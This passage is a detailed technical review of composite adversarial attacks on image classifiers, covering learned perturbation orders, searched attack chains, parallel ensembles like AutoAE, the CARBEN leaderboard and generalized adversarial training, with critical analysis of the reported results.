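Suppose the loss rises by 10 for every unit by which the pixel gets lighter. The gradient for brightness in the second step is then 10 × 0.53 = 5.3, because 0.53 is the pixel value that brightness would produce there. The same kind of calculation gives the other three entries. With brightness in the first column and contrast in the second, the gradient is

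$$\begin{pmatrix}4.60&2.99\\5.30&4.29\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the old weights of 0.5 and taking exponentials gives the first matrix below. The next two show the first division of the rows and then of the columns, and the last is the final result:

$$\begin{pmatrix}164&33\\330&120\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.83&0.17\\0.73&0.27\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0.53&0.38\\0.47&0.62\end{pmatrix}\to\cdots\to\begin{pmatrix}0.57&0.43\\0.43&0.57\end{pmatrix}.$$

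The gradient favours brightness in both steps, because applying it twice would make the pixel lightest. Normalisation prevents this by making each component's weights add up to 1. Brightness then gets the larger weight in the first step and contrast in the second, the order that gives 0.52.

An assignment step turns the weights back into an order. The paper's formula takes the largest entry in each row, but with three or more components this can select the same component twice. The paper also names the Hungarian algorithm, which avoids this problem by choosing a different component for each step to maximize the total weight.

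The first version of the method, in *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021), multiplies the old weights by the exponential of the gradient, whereas the newer version adds them to the gradient before taking the exponential. The two rules give the same result when the weights start equal, but differ once the weights favour one order. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the gradient is zero, the 2021 rule leaves them unchanged, while the newer rule moves them to 0.69 and 0.31. The newer rule therefore pulls the weights back towards equality unless the gradient keeps supporting the same order.

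### Learned order against random order

Hsiung and colleagues compared the learned order with a random one. The table shows some of the attack success rates, in per cent.

| Data and training | Components | Random order | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | five semantic | 37.4 | 53.6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on noise | five semantic | 63.8 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on noise | all six | 87.6 | 95.8 |
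| ImageNet, trained on noise | five semantic | 77.6 | 85.6 |
| ImageNet, trained on noise | all six | 88.7 | 95.5 |

Across all models, learning the order raised the success rate by an average of 9 points on CIFAR-10, 7 on ImageNet, and about 8 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. These averages include ordinary models under the six-component attack, where the random order already succeeded on nearly every image and left almost no room for improvement.

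For the six-component attack on CIFAR-10, Hsiung and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times with different starting values. They report a significant difference for all models (p < 0.001), presumably excluding the ordinary ones, whose accuracy was 0.0% under both orders. They do not report ten runs for the other comparisons.

Part of the gain with six components could come from putting noise last, as the two-component test suggests doing. A random order does so only one time in six. This can't be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-10 the learned order also gained an average of 10 points with the five semantic components alone, without noise.

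The gain from learning the order also depends on the implementation. In Tsai and colleagues' 2021 experiments, a noise-trained CIFAR-10 model kept 44.4% accuracy under the five semantic components in random order and 25.1% in learned order. The 2023 figures are 31.5% and 21.3%. Both attacks became stronger, but the random-order attack improved more, so the gain fell from 19 points to 10.

The order can even change which model looks most robust. Hsiung and colleagues ranked ten leading noise-trained models under both the random and the learned order, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.16. Leading models tend to have similar accuracies, so small changes can reorder them. Still, a model's rank under one kind of order is a poor predictor of its rank under the other.

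### Repeated tries

Scheduled CAA runs for up to five rounds and stops when the classifier first makes a mistake, so an image counts as a success if any of up to five orders fools the classifier. The published algorithm also allows several rounds in random order, reshuffling before each one, but Hsiung and colleagues do not state how many rounds the random attack had in their comparison.

If the random-order attack had only one try, the learned order's advantage could come from its extra tries. Against the noise-trained CIFAR-10 model, the six-component attack failed on 12.4% of images in random order and 4.2% in learned order. Four more tries that each fooled about a quarter of the remaining images would produce the same improvement without any learning.

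Repeated tries seem to matter less than this, because turning off early stopping lowers the attack's success rate by only about 2 points, even though the attack then returns only the result of its last round. If each round starts afresh, as the published algorithm implies, a single try with the final order is nearly as good as the best of five. Most of the gain would then come from the order itself. This evidence is indirect, and a fairer test would give both attacks the same number of rounds.

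### Comparison with every possible order

Hsiung and colleagues call the learned order optimal, but they did not compare it with all 120 orders of five components or all 720 orders of six. No one else seems to have published this comparison. The learned order beats a random one, but we don't know how close it comes to the best order.

Trying all 120 orders of five components is practical. With ten search steps per component, it takes at most 6,000 gradient steps per image, and early stopping would avoid many of them. AutoAttack, a standard set of four noise attacks, uses about 4,850. Trying all 720 orders of six components would take up to 43,200 steps per image, which is still feasible for a few hundred images.

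There is some evidence that allowing a perturbation type to appear more than once makes much better sequences possible. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, searched for sequences of the five semantic perturbations, with repeats allowed. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, their attack succeeded on 49.1% of images, compared with 35.5% for scheduled CAA, and the altered images were closer to the originals in L2 distance.

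Repeating a perturbation type did not increase its total budget. If rotation appeared twice, each turn could be at most 5 degrees instead of 10. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues lengthened one sequence from three components to five by repeating rotation and saturation, which raised the success rate from 23.8% to 35.5%.

Two turns of up to 5 degrees can't rotate the image further than one turn of up to 10, so the gain probably comes mostly from better searching. Repeating a component gives it a second set of steps, which are finer if the step size shrinks with the interval, as it does in Hsiung and colleagues' attack. The attack can also readjust the component after another one has changed the image.

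### Searching over attack algorithms

In searched CAA, each attack algorithm starts from the image the previous one produced. Mao and colleagues argue that an early attack can bring the image close to the classifier's decision boundary, which makes the next attack easier.

The pool of 32 operations contains six L-infinity attacks, six L2 attacks, 19 unrestricted attacks and an identity step that leaves the image unchanged. The identity step lets the search skip a position and find shorter chains. The evaluation counts successes from shorter versions of the chain, so a later attack can't undo an earlier success.

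In the L-infinity and L2 versions, the search chooses the attacks, their order, and the size limit and number of steps for each attack. The size limit and number of steps can each take eight values. With six L-infinity attacks plus the identity operation, a chain of three has (8 × 8 × 7)³ possible settings, or about 90 million.

Mao and colleagues search these with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm. It starts with 20 random chains and creates ten new ones in each of 40 generations, by combining parts of existing chains and making random changes. It favours chains that no other chain beats on both strength and cost. To select the final chain, Mao and colleagues minimise

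$$-\sum_x\big[F(s(x))\neq y\big]+\alpha\sum_i t_i.$$

The first term counts the images that chain $s$ causes classifier $F$ to misclassify. The second adds up the steps $t_i$ of each attack, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty per step.

The genetic search took three GPU-days and reduced a noise-trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 49.18%. The best of 100 random chains reduced it only to 52.09%, making it a weaker attack than the best single attack in the pool. However, the genetic search tried about 420 chains, so this comparison favours it.

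### Chains that stay inside one Lp ball

The table compares searched CAA with other attacks on the noise-trained CIFAR-10 model, using L-infinity noise of up to 8/255. A gradient evaluation is one calculation of the model's gradient, so the last column shows how much computation each attack uses.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.95% | 1,000 |
| Best single attack from the pool | 50.12% | 900 |
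| Three attacks from the pool, run separately | 49.58% | 800 |
| AutoAttack | 49.25% | 4,850 |
| Searched CAA | 49.18% | 800 |

Searched CAA's main advantage over AutoAttack is speed. It needs about one-sixth of the computation, but fools the model on only seven more images out of 10,000. It fools the model on 40 more images than three attacks run separately with the same amount of computation. The gain over AutoAttack was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy was 38.30% under CAA and 40.03% under AutoAttack, but that test used only 1,000 images, so the difference is about 17 images.

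These results do not isolate the effect of order. The search changes the attacks, their sizes and their steps at the same time, and Mao and colleagues do not test the winning attacks in other orders. The winning chain uses the same strong attack twice and then a third attack with a different loss function, so the gain may come mainly from the variety of attacks.

Longer chains also leave little for the later attacks to do. In the best five-attack chain that Mao and colleagues list in their appendix, the last two attacks have size limits of only 2/255 and 1/255.

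### Chains that mix perturbation types

Mao and colleagues' best-known example combines a spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the image, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which adds noise in a single step. The model starts at 90% accuracy. The better of the two attacks alone lowers this to 65%, and using whichever attack works on each image lowers it to 56%. Applying FGSM after the spatial attack lowers it to 30%.

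The chain produces 26 percentage points more error than the ensemble of the two attacks. The model classified at least 26 of every 100 images correctly after each attack alone but misclassified them after the two in sequence. However, the chain can also change an image more, because it applies both rotation and noise. Mao and colleagues present the figures as an illustration and do not name the model or the budgets.

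The unrestricted version of searched CAA had a much larger effect. Mao and colleagues tested it on Bird&Bicycle, a two-class task from a public contest, against the two leading defences. The components were mostly mild image corruptions such as fog and blur, plus a spatial attack and SPSA, a noise attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Each defence kept nearly 100% accuracy against every component alone, but the searched chains lowered accuracy to 7.9% and 4.0%.

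Here the search chose only the components and their order, and kept each component's strength fixed. The total change can still vary, since a chain can add fog twice and then noise. Mao and colleagues show sample images and argue that the images remain clear, but they report no test in which people labelled them.

All five unrestricted chains that Mao and colleagues illustrate end with SPSA noise, which fits the pattern in the two-component test. The noise comes last here because most of the corruptions do not adapt to the model, so applying one after the noise would change the image even if that made the noise ineffective.

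### Running attacks in parallel

A simpler alternative is to start every attack from the original image and keep any result that fools the model. There is then no order to choose, and the changes from different attacks do not accumulate. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2023) introduced AutoAE, which automatically builds an ensemble of such attacks. It repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that give the largest increase in success rate per step. It stops when no attack raises the success rate or when the next one would exceed the limit on total steps.

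This greedy method has a guarantee because attacks run in parallel have diminishing returns. An image counts only once no matter how many attacks fool it, so adding an attack to an ensemble never helps more than adding it to a subset of that ensemble.

Suppose the best possible ensemble uses $T$ steps and AutoAE's current ensemble falls short of its success rate by a gap $\Delta$. Adding the whole of the best ensemble would close the gap, at an average of at least $\Delta/T$ per step. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of its attacks must gain that much per step when added alone. AutoAE picks the attack with the highest gain per step, so adding an attack of $t$ steps leaves at most a fraction $1-t/T$ of the gap. By the time AutoAE has used $T$ steps, at most $1/e$ of the original gap remains. Its success rate is therefore at least

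$$1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 63\%$$

of the best that any ensemble from the same pool could achieve with the same number of steps. Liu and colleagues also show that, with no limit on total steps, the expected number of steps that AutoAE needs is at most four times the minimum.

The guarantee is loose compared with the differences between these attacks. If the best ensemble fooled 50% of images, the guaranteed minimum for AutoAE's ensemble would be only 31.6%. The guarantee also applies only to the model and images that AutoAE used to build the ensemble.

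Liu and colleagues compared AutoAE with searched CAA on 13 defences against L-infinity or L2 noise, and AutoAE did slightly better. It reduced accuracy more on nine defences, equally on three and less on one. No difference exceeded 0.09 percentage points, or nine images in 10,000. Searched CAA had a separate chain for each defence, while AutoAE used one ensemble for all the L-infinity defences and another for all the L2 ones. These results give little sign that chaining attacks beats running them in parallel within a single Lp ball.

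Liu and colleagues' general ensemble left the leading CIFAR-10 defence with 66.53% accuracy, close to the previous best of 66.56%. They also report that an ensemble built specifically for that defence, from the same pool of attacks, left it with only 46.3%. Such a large drop is hard to believe without independent confirmation.

Parallel attacks can't replace chains that mix perturbation types. On Bird&Bicycle, almost no component fooled either defence by itself, so AutoAE would find almost nothing worth adding and stop almost immediately. The chains fooled both defences on more than 90% of images because their components worked together, and the diminishing-returns argument does not apply to such combinations.

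### Work from 2025 and 2026

No new method for learning the order of perturbation types seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *DASH*, the 2025 attack by Nafi and colleagues, learns to blend noise attacks but not to order different types. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) combines different kinds of attack on a machine-learning system, such as copying a model and creating adversarial examples, rather than several perturbations of one image.

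A US patent from May 2026 (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2026) covers choosing an order for a composite attack and using the results to train a neural network. Its inventors include all four scheduled CAA authors. They applied for it in 2023, and it appears to describe that earlier method.

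## How accuracy falls as perturbation types are added

Hsiung and colleagues also measured how much stronger scheduled CAA becomes with more perturbation types. On ImageNet, they started with hue and added one type at a time. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained on L-infinity noise.

| Perturbation types | Ordinary training | Trained on noise |
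|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 62.4 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| Hue, saturation | 45.8 | 33.9 |
| Hue, saturation, rotation | 33.4 | 21.9 |
| The same with brightness | 25.8 | 14.4 |
| The same with contrast | 21.1 | 9.0 |
| The same with noise | 0.0 | 2.8 |

Hue alone causes 24 of the 53 points of accuracy that the noise-trained model loses to the five semantic types, as expected when the attack can change hue almost without limit. The ordinary model's accuracy is zero because noise alone already fools it on every image.

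The 2.8% accuracy is probably too high, because the composite attacks use plain PGD for the noise to save time. The same model keeps 33.5% accuracy against noise from PGD but 28.9% against AutoAttack (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary Material*).

Each perturbation type does more harm when added to a composite attack than alone. The next table compares the two effects for the noise-trained model. The last column shows the fall in accuracy at each step as a percentage of the accuracy remaining before that step.

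| Type added | Success rate alone | Share of remaining accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Rotation | 19.9% | 35.4% |
| Brightness | 14.6% | 34.2% |
| Contrast | 10.8% | 37.5% |
| Noise | 46.3% | 68.9% |

Contrast does more than three times its usual damage when it is added, even though the images left at each step have already withstood an attack with the earlier types and might be expected to be harder to fool than average. This may be partly because contrast overlaps with brightness. Adding a type also gives the attack ten more search steps per round and more orders to choose from.

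Accuracy depends on which types the attacker combines as well as on how many. The noise-trained model has 9.2% accuracy against hue, rotation and noise combined, about the same as against all five semantic types. Its accuracy is 21.9% if saturation replaces the noise. Against brightness, contrast and noise, its accuracy is 16.2%, so the model also does badly when the attacker can't change the hue.

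### Separate and combined damage

If a composite attack fooled the model only on images where one of the five semantic types could do so alone, it would be no stronger than trying each type separately. Hsiung and colleagues did not measure accuracy against this union of the five types, but their success rates for single types allow two rough calculations, neither of which is in their papers.

The first calculation adds up the success rates, as in the earlier test of recolouring with noise, to find the lowest accuracy the perturbations could produce if each acted separately. For the noise-trained ImageNet model, the rates for hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast add up to 91.9%. The model would then still be right on 8.1% of the images it initially classified correctly, or about 5% of all test images.

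The second calculation assumes independence, meaning that an image's resistance to one type tells us nothing about its resistance to another. The share of images that withstand all five types is then the product of the five survival rates:

$$62.4\% \times 0.601 \times 0.933 \times 0.801 \times 0.854 \times 0.892 \approx 21\%.$$

The table lists both results alongside the accuracies that Hsiung and colleagues measured, all for ResNet-50 networks. The GAT models were trained on composite examples with the components in random order.

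| Data and training | Lowest possible from separate damage | Independence | Measured, random order | Measured, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 25% | 36% | 31.2% | 20.6% |
| ImageNet, noise | 5% | 21% | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet, GAT | 39% | 41% | 43.5% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 68% | 70% | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 42% | 50% | 31.5% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, GAT | 70% | 70% | 69.9% | 66.0% |

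The clearest evidence that combining perturbation types adds damage comes from CIFAR-10. On images the noise-trained model initially classified correctly, the success rates of the single-type attacks add up to 51.3%, so together those attacks fooled it on at most that share. The composite attack in learned order fooled it on 75.5%. At least 24% of the initially correct images were therefore misclassified only when the types were combined. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the figure is at least 25%.

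On ImageNet, the noise-trained model's accuracy is 9.0%, well below the 21% expected if the five types acted independently, but still above the 5% possible if each type fooled different images. An attacker who picked the best single type for each image might in principle match the combined attack, but only if the five types fooled almost entirely different images, which seems unlikely.

Assuming that failures under different perturbation types are independent gives only a baseline, because some images are more vulnerable than others to any perturbation. Suppose two types each fool a model on 20% of images, and that for any given image, failing under one type doesn't change the chance of failing under the other. If all images are equally vulnerable, 64% withstand both types. If instead half the images are immune and the other half fail under each type 40% of the time, each type still succeeds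 on 20% of images overall, but 68% withstand both because the failures overlap more.

Real images surely differ in this way, so purely separate damage should usually leave accuracy above the independence figure. This makes the results for the noise-trained models more striking. The close match for the ImageNet GAT model also doesn't show that the types act independently on it, because overlapping failures may raise its accuracy while combined damage lowers it by a similar amount.

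The match isn't very precise either. The success rate for hue on the GAT model has a reported uncertainty of 3.2 points, which moves the prediction by about 1.6 points. Using accuracies instead of success rates also raises the prediction slightly, from 41% to 43% for GAT and from 21% to 22% for the noise-trained model. The two measures differ because the attack begins with a random perturbation, which occasionally corrects an image that the model had got wrong.

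### Repeated tries

Some of the apparent combined damage could come from extra tries at each image, since a composite attack can change the order of its perturbations and a single-type attack can't. If two unrelated tries each left the noise-trained ImageNet model correct on 34% of the images it initially classified correctly, only about 12% of those images would still be classified correctly under both. Its accuracy would be about 7%, below the 9.0% that Hsiung and colleagues measured.

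The tries are closely related, though, because they use the same image, the same types and, in the published algorithm, the same starting values for every component. Counting only the last try lowers the attack's success rate by about 2 points. This would raise the model's accuracy from 9% to about 10%, still less than half of the accuracy expected under independence.

Weak searches for the single perturbation types are a bigger worry. The coarse hue search can miss harmful colours, so a composite attack may find an error that a finer search over hue alone would also have found. Separate damage could explain the noise-trained model's result on CIFAR-10 only if the single-type success rates added up to at least 75.5%, instead of 51.3%, and the types fooled the model on different images. Searching each single type on a fine grid would show how much of the gap remains.

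### Noise training can make semantic attacks easier

The ordinary models in these experiments withstand semantic changes better than the noise-trained ones. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 44.2% accuracy under the five semantic types applied in the learned order, and the noise-trained one keeps 21.3%. The attack success rates follow the same pattern, so the ordinary model's higher initial accuracy explains only part of the gap.

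| Perturbation types | Ordinary training | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| Saturation | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Rotation | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Brightness | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Contrast | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| All five, learned order | 53.6% | 75.5% |

Hsiung and colleagues tested seven noise-trained models across CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN. All seven had lower accuracy under the five semantic types than the ordinary model with the same architecture. On SVHN, for example, the ordinary model's accuracy was 68.7% and the noise-trained model's was 34.7%.

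One possible reason is that noise training makes a network rely less on fine texture, which noise can easily change, and more on broad patterns of light and dark. Changes in brightness and contrast alter those broad patterns, and their attack success rates rise the most of any type on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where the noise budget is half as large, noise training raises the success rate only from 9.5% to 14.6% for brightness and from 5.9% to 10.8% for contrast. This is consistent with training on stronger noise reducing semantic robustness more, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

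The size of the effect may also depend on the attack. Noise training gave a slight advantage against Hosseini and Poovendran's random colour shifts. Their attack changed only hue and saturation, whereas the largest differences in the table are for brightness and contrast. The two results are compatible, but they do not show whether noise training makes a model weaker against colour changes or just easier for a ten-step search to fool.

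Noise training still helps slightly when the attack includes noise, but 3.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 0.0% is of little practical use.

### The CARBEN benchmark

Most comparisons of robust models use attacks within a single Lp ball. RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also has a ranking for common image corruptions. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) introduced a website and leaderboard for composite attacks.

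Visitors to the website can move sliders for the six perturbation types and watch a model's prediction change. The sliders always apply the types in the same order, with noise first and rotation last. They show what the perturbations look like, but they don't search for the most harmful settings. Another page shows ready-made images for every combination and order.

The leaderboard reports accuracy without an attack, under AutoAttack, under the five semantic types and under all six types. It assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model, and it ranks models by their accuracy under all six types. These were the top three entries for each dataset in 2022, with accuracies in per cent.

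| Data and training | No attack | AutoAttack | Five semantic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, GAT | 85.4 | 41.9 | 70.3 | 21.7 |
| CIFAR-10, noise with generated images | 85.6 | 56.9 | 22.2 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, the same method with a larger network | 88.7 | 66.1 | 17.4 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, GAT | 60.0 | 20.9 | 36.2 | 11.7 |
| ImageNet, noise | 62.4 | 28.9 | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, noise with a wider network | 68.4 | 38.1 | 9.8 | 1.3 |

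On both datasets, these three models rank in the opposite order under AutoAttack. The larger CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with an additional 100 million synthetic images, has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack but the lowest under all six types. Greater robustness to noise evidently doesn't necessarily bring greater robustness to composite attacks.

The GAT models have an advantage in this ranking because they were trained on the attack the leaderboard uses. Their lead shows that training can improve resistance to these six perturbation types within these budgets, but not how the models would compare under a different mixture, such as noise with flow.

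Hsiung and colleagues say in their code repository that they maintain the leaderboard, and they invite researchers to submit models through an online form. The 20 models that can be downloaded from the repository are those from the 2023 paper, and the software versions listed there date from 2022 or earlier. It is unclear whether the leaderboard includes any newer models, so its rankings may not reflect the best current defences.

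### Rank correlations from ten models

Hsiung and colleagues' ranking of ten leading noise-trained models also compared composite attacks with AutoAttack. The ten were the top RobustBench models for L-infinity noise on CIFAR-10. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For ten models without ties, it is

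$$\rho = 1-\frac{\sum d^2}{165},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings.

The published correlations are 0.16, 0.36 and 0.38, but the two papers label the lowest one differently.

| Correlation | Label in the 2022 paper | Label in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | AutoAttack and the five semantic types | random order and learned order |
| 0.36 | not given | AutoAttack and random order |
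| 0.38 | AutoAttack and all six types | AutoAttack and learned order |

The labels for 0.38 are compatible if the 2022 figure used the learned order. The labels for 0.16 conflict, and the 2022 version is more plausible. In Hsiung and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 results, six adversarially trained models other than GAT rank in the same order under the five semantic types, whether the attack order is random or learned. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match exactly only once in 720 times.

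The correlation comes from a different set of ten models, whose ranking may change more easily than that of these six. Even so, a correlation of only 0.16 between random and learned order would be surprising. If the 2022 label is right, these figures give no reason to think that learning the order changes which models look most robust.

All three correlations are also very uncertain because they are based on only ten models. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.38 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.8, and a value would have to reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero. A single model can also change the result substantially. If two rankings are identical, moving the first model to last place in one of them lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.45.

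Choosing only the top ten models probably lowers the correlation as well, and a wider range of models might show a clearer relationship, though not necessarily a positive one. The four noise-trained CIFAR-10 models in the 2023 paper rank in opposite orders under AutoAttack and under the five semantic types applied in learned order. The most accurate model under AutoAttack (56.2%) is the least accurate under the semantic types (7.9%). But this is also weak evidence, because three of the four models are within two percentage points of each other under the semantic types and the fourth has a different architecture.

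Hsiung and colleagues conclude that testing only within an Lp ball gives an incomplete and biased picture of robustness. The accuracies are much better evidence than the correlations that the picture is incomplete. A model with 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack but 4.9% under six combined perturbation types is clearly not robust in general, whatever its rank among the ten models.

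## Adversarial training on composite examples

The models at the top of the 2022 CARBEN leaderboard were trained with generalized adversarial training (GAT), which Tsai and colleagues first described in 2021 and Hsiung and colleagues tested more extensively. GAT keeps the training formula that Mądry and colleagues used for noise but changes the inner maximum to $\max_{x_{\text{adv}} \in \mathcal{B}(x)} L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$. Here $\mathcal{B}(x)$ contains every image that the six components of scheduled CAA can make from $x$, in any order and with each component at any strength in its interval. Solving the inner problem exactly would require finding the worst order and strengths for every training image, so GAT approximates the solution with a shortened version of scheduled CAA.

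### The training loop

Training starts from a network that already resists L-infinity noise. For each batch of images, GAT picks one order for the six components, either at random or with the order-scheduling algorithm. Component-wise PGD then takes seven steps on each component in turn, and the network trains on the resulting images.

GAT switches off scheduled CAA's early stopping during training. Otherwise, an image misclassified after a hue shift alone would skip the later perturbations, and the network would learn little about them.

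The training attack is weaker than the test attack, which takes ten steps per component. The training steps are also coarser, because step size depends on the number of steps. Each covers about 18% of the interval instead of 12.5%, so the hue moves by 64 degrees per step instead of 45.

One pass through the six components takes 42 gradient calculations, and updating the weights takes one more. Noise training with seven steps needs only eight in total, so a GAT update should cost roughly five times as much. Hsiung and colleagues give these training times, on eight V100 graphics processors for CIFAR-10 and 64 for ImageNet:

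| Data and network | Random order | Learned order |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 16 hours | 28 hours |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 28 hours | 55 hours |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | about 3 days | not trained |

The ImageNet run therefore took about 4,600 processor-hours, while the CIFAR-10 run that used the fewest took 128. These times appear to exclude the initial training on noise. Hsiung and colleagues used only random order on ImageNet to save time, since both kinds of order had produced competitive models on CIFAR-10.

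### Starting point and loss function

Hsiung and colleagues found training from scratch unstable and attributed this to the number of perturbation types. As evidence, their supplement plots accuracy on unaltered images, which was higher for the fine-tuned networks than for most of those trained from scratch. It does not report robust accuracy for the networks trained from scratch.

A likely explanation is that six full-strength components can make an untrained network misclassify almost every image, which gives it a poor training signal. A noise-trained network has already learned to handle the hardest component. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly on GAT, for example by starting with narrow intervals and widening them.

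The choice of loss function also mattered a great deal. The Mądry loss trains only on the attacked image. The TRADES loss trains on the original image and adds a penalty when the attack changes the network's output $f$:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{x_{\text{adv}}\in\mathcal{B}(x)}L\big(f(x),f(x_{\text{adv}})\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, for networks fine-tuned with components in random order and tested with the learned order.

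| Network and loss | Five semantic types | All six types |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Mądry | 66.0 | 18.8 |
| ResNet-50, TRADES | 40.4 | 3.7 |
| WideResNet-34, Mądry | 67.8 | 20.1 |
| WideResNet-34, TRADES | 34.0 | 5.0 |

The ResNet-50 trained with the TRADES loss scored 3.7% under all six perturbation types, the same as a network trained on noise alone. Hsiung and colleagues don't explain the failure or give the value of $\lambda$, so a different value might have worked better. They used the Mądry loss for their main results.

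### What GAT gains and loses

The next table compares three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. All composite attacks use the learned order, and the figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | Trained on noise | GAT, random order | GAT, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| AutoAttack | 49.2 | 38.7 | 41.9 |
| Hue | 70.8 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Saturation | 84.8 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
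| Rotation | 79.5 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| Brightness | 77.0 | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| Contrast | 79.9 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| Hue, rotation, noise | 18.8 | 33.3 | 36.6 |
| Five semantic types | 21.3 | 66.0 | 66.6 |
| All six types | 3.7 | 18.8 | 21.8 |

Training on composite examples in learned order raises accuracy under all six perturbation types by 18.1 percentage points, to 21.8%, which is still low. It lowers accuracy by 7.3 points under AutoAttack and by 4.9 points when there is no attack. Whether that is a good trade depends on which attacks the model will face.

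Testing each semantic type separately would miss most of GAT's benefit. GAT is about ten points better against hue and three against brightness. It is slightly worse against rotation and contrast and four points worse against saturation, mainly because it starts from a lower accuracy. Against all five together, it is 45 points better.

Composite training removes most of the damage that semantic types do together, but noise still does much more harm in a mixture than alone. Under plain PGD noise, the network trained with a learned attack order keeps 46.6% accuracy, or 57% of the images it initially gets right. If noise did the same proportional damage after the semantic changes, accuracy under all six types would be about 38%, but it is 21.8%. This may be partly because a later contrast or saturation change amplifies the noise.

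Training with the learned order instead of a random one raises accuracy by 3.0 points under all six types, 3.2 under AutoAttack and only 0.6 under the five semantic types. The extra time therefore seems to improve mainly resistance to noise. On the WideResNet-34, accuracy under the semantic types fell by 1.1 points. Hsiung and colleagues see a trade-off between noise and semantic robustness. They did not test whether the random-order model would catch up if trained for as many hours.

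On ImageNet, GAT with random order raises accuracy under the five semantic types from 9.0% to 38.9%, and under all six from 2.8% to 11.8%. Accuracy on unaltered images falls only from 62.4% to 60.0%, but accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 28.9% to 20.9%. This second drop also limits the gains against mixtures that include noise. Under brightness, contrast and noise, GAT reaches 18.4% accuracy, only 2.2 points above the noise-trained model.

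SVHN, the house-number dataset, gave the best result for unaltered images. GAT with learned order classified 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 90.3% for a network trained on noise with TRADES. Under all six perturbation types, accuracy was 28.2% for GAT and 10.6% for the TRADES network.

On SVHN, however, GAT's 28.2% accuracy under composite attacks is probably more inflated than the 10.6% it is compared with, because those attacks use plain PGD for their noise. Under plain PGD noise alone, GAT looks slightly more robust than the noise-trained network (54.1% against 53.3%), but under AutoAttack it is clearly less robust (38.2% against 44.2%). The ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't show this problem, since AutoAttack lowers their accuracy by four or five points more than PGD does, with or without GAT.

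### How much plain augmentation explains

GAT trains a network on colour changes and rotations that were absent from the noise-trained models' adversarial training. Some of its gain could come from this exposure alone, without any search for harmful settings. To test this, Hsiung and colleagues applied random semantic changes to a copy of the CIFAR-10 training images, in random order and at random strengths, and then ran ordinary noise training on these images. The experiment covers only the WideResNet-34, and the figures below are accuracies in per cent under the learned order.

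| Training | No attack | Five semantic types | All six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (TRADES) | 84.9 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| Random changes, from scratch | 84.9 | 12.6 | 1.6 |
| Random changes, from an ordinary network | 88.1 | 28.5 | 3.9 |
| Random changes, from a noise-trained network | 85.4 | 47.5 | 9.8 |
| GAT, random order | 83.4 | 67.8 | 20.1 |

When training starts from a noise-trained network, as in GAT, plain augmentation with random changes raises accuracy under the semantic types by 39.4 points. GAT with random order raises it by 59.7, so plain augmentation accounts for about two thirds of the semantic gain. Under all six types, it accounts for 8.3 of 18.6 points, a little under half. Accuracy on unaltered images is two points higher with plain augmentation than with GAT.

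The starting point matters as much as the augmentation. Training on the same altered images gives 47.5% when it starts from a noise-trained network and 12.6% when it starts from scratch. The fine-tuned networks also had more training overall, so better starting weights may not explain all of the difference.

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that order scheduling and component-wise PGD are both essential. The table doesn't support that conclusion for scheduling, because GAT with random order reaches 67.8% without it. The table suggests that searching for harmful strengths helps, but the comparison also changes two other things.

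One difference is that GAT makes new images throughout training, whereas Hsiung and colleagues generated the randomly altered images in advance. Drawing new random changes for each batch would take almost no extra compute and would probably work better than reusing a fixed set.

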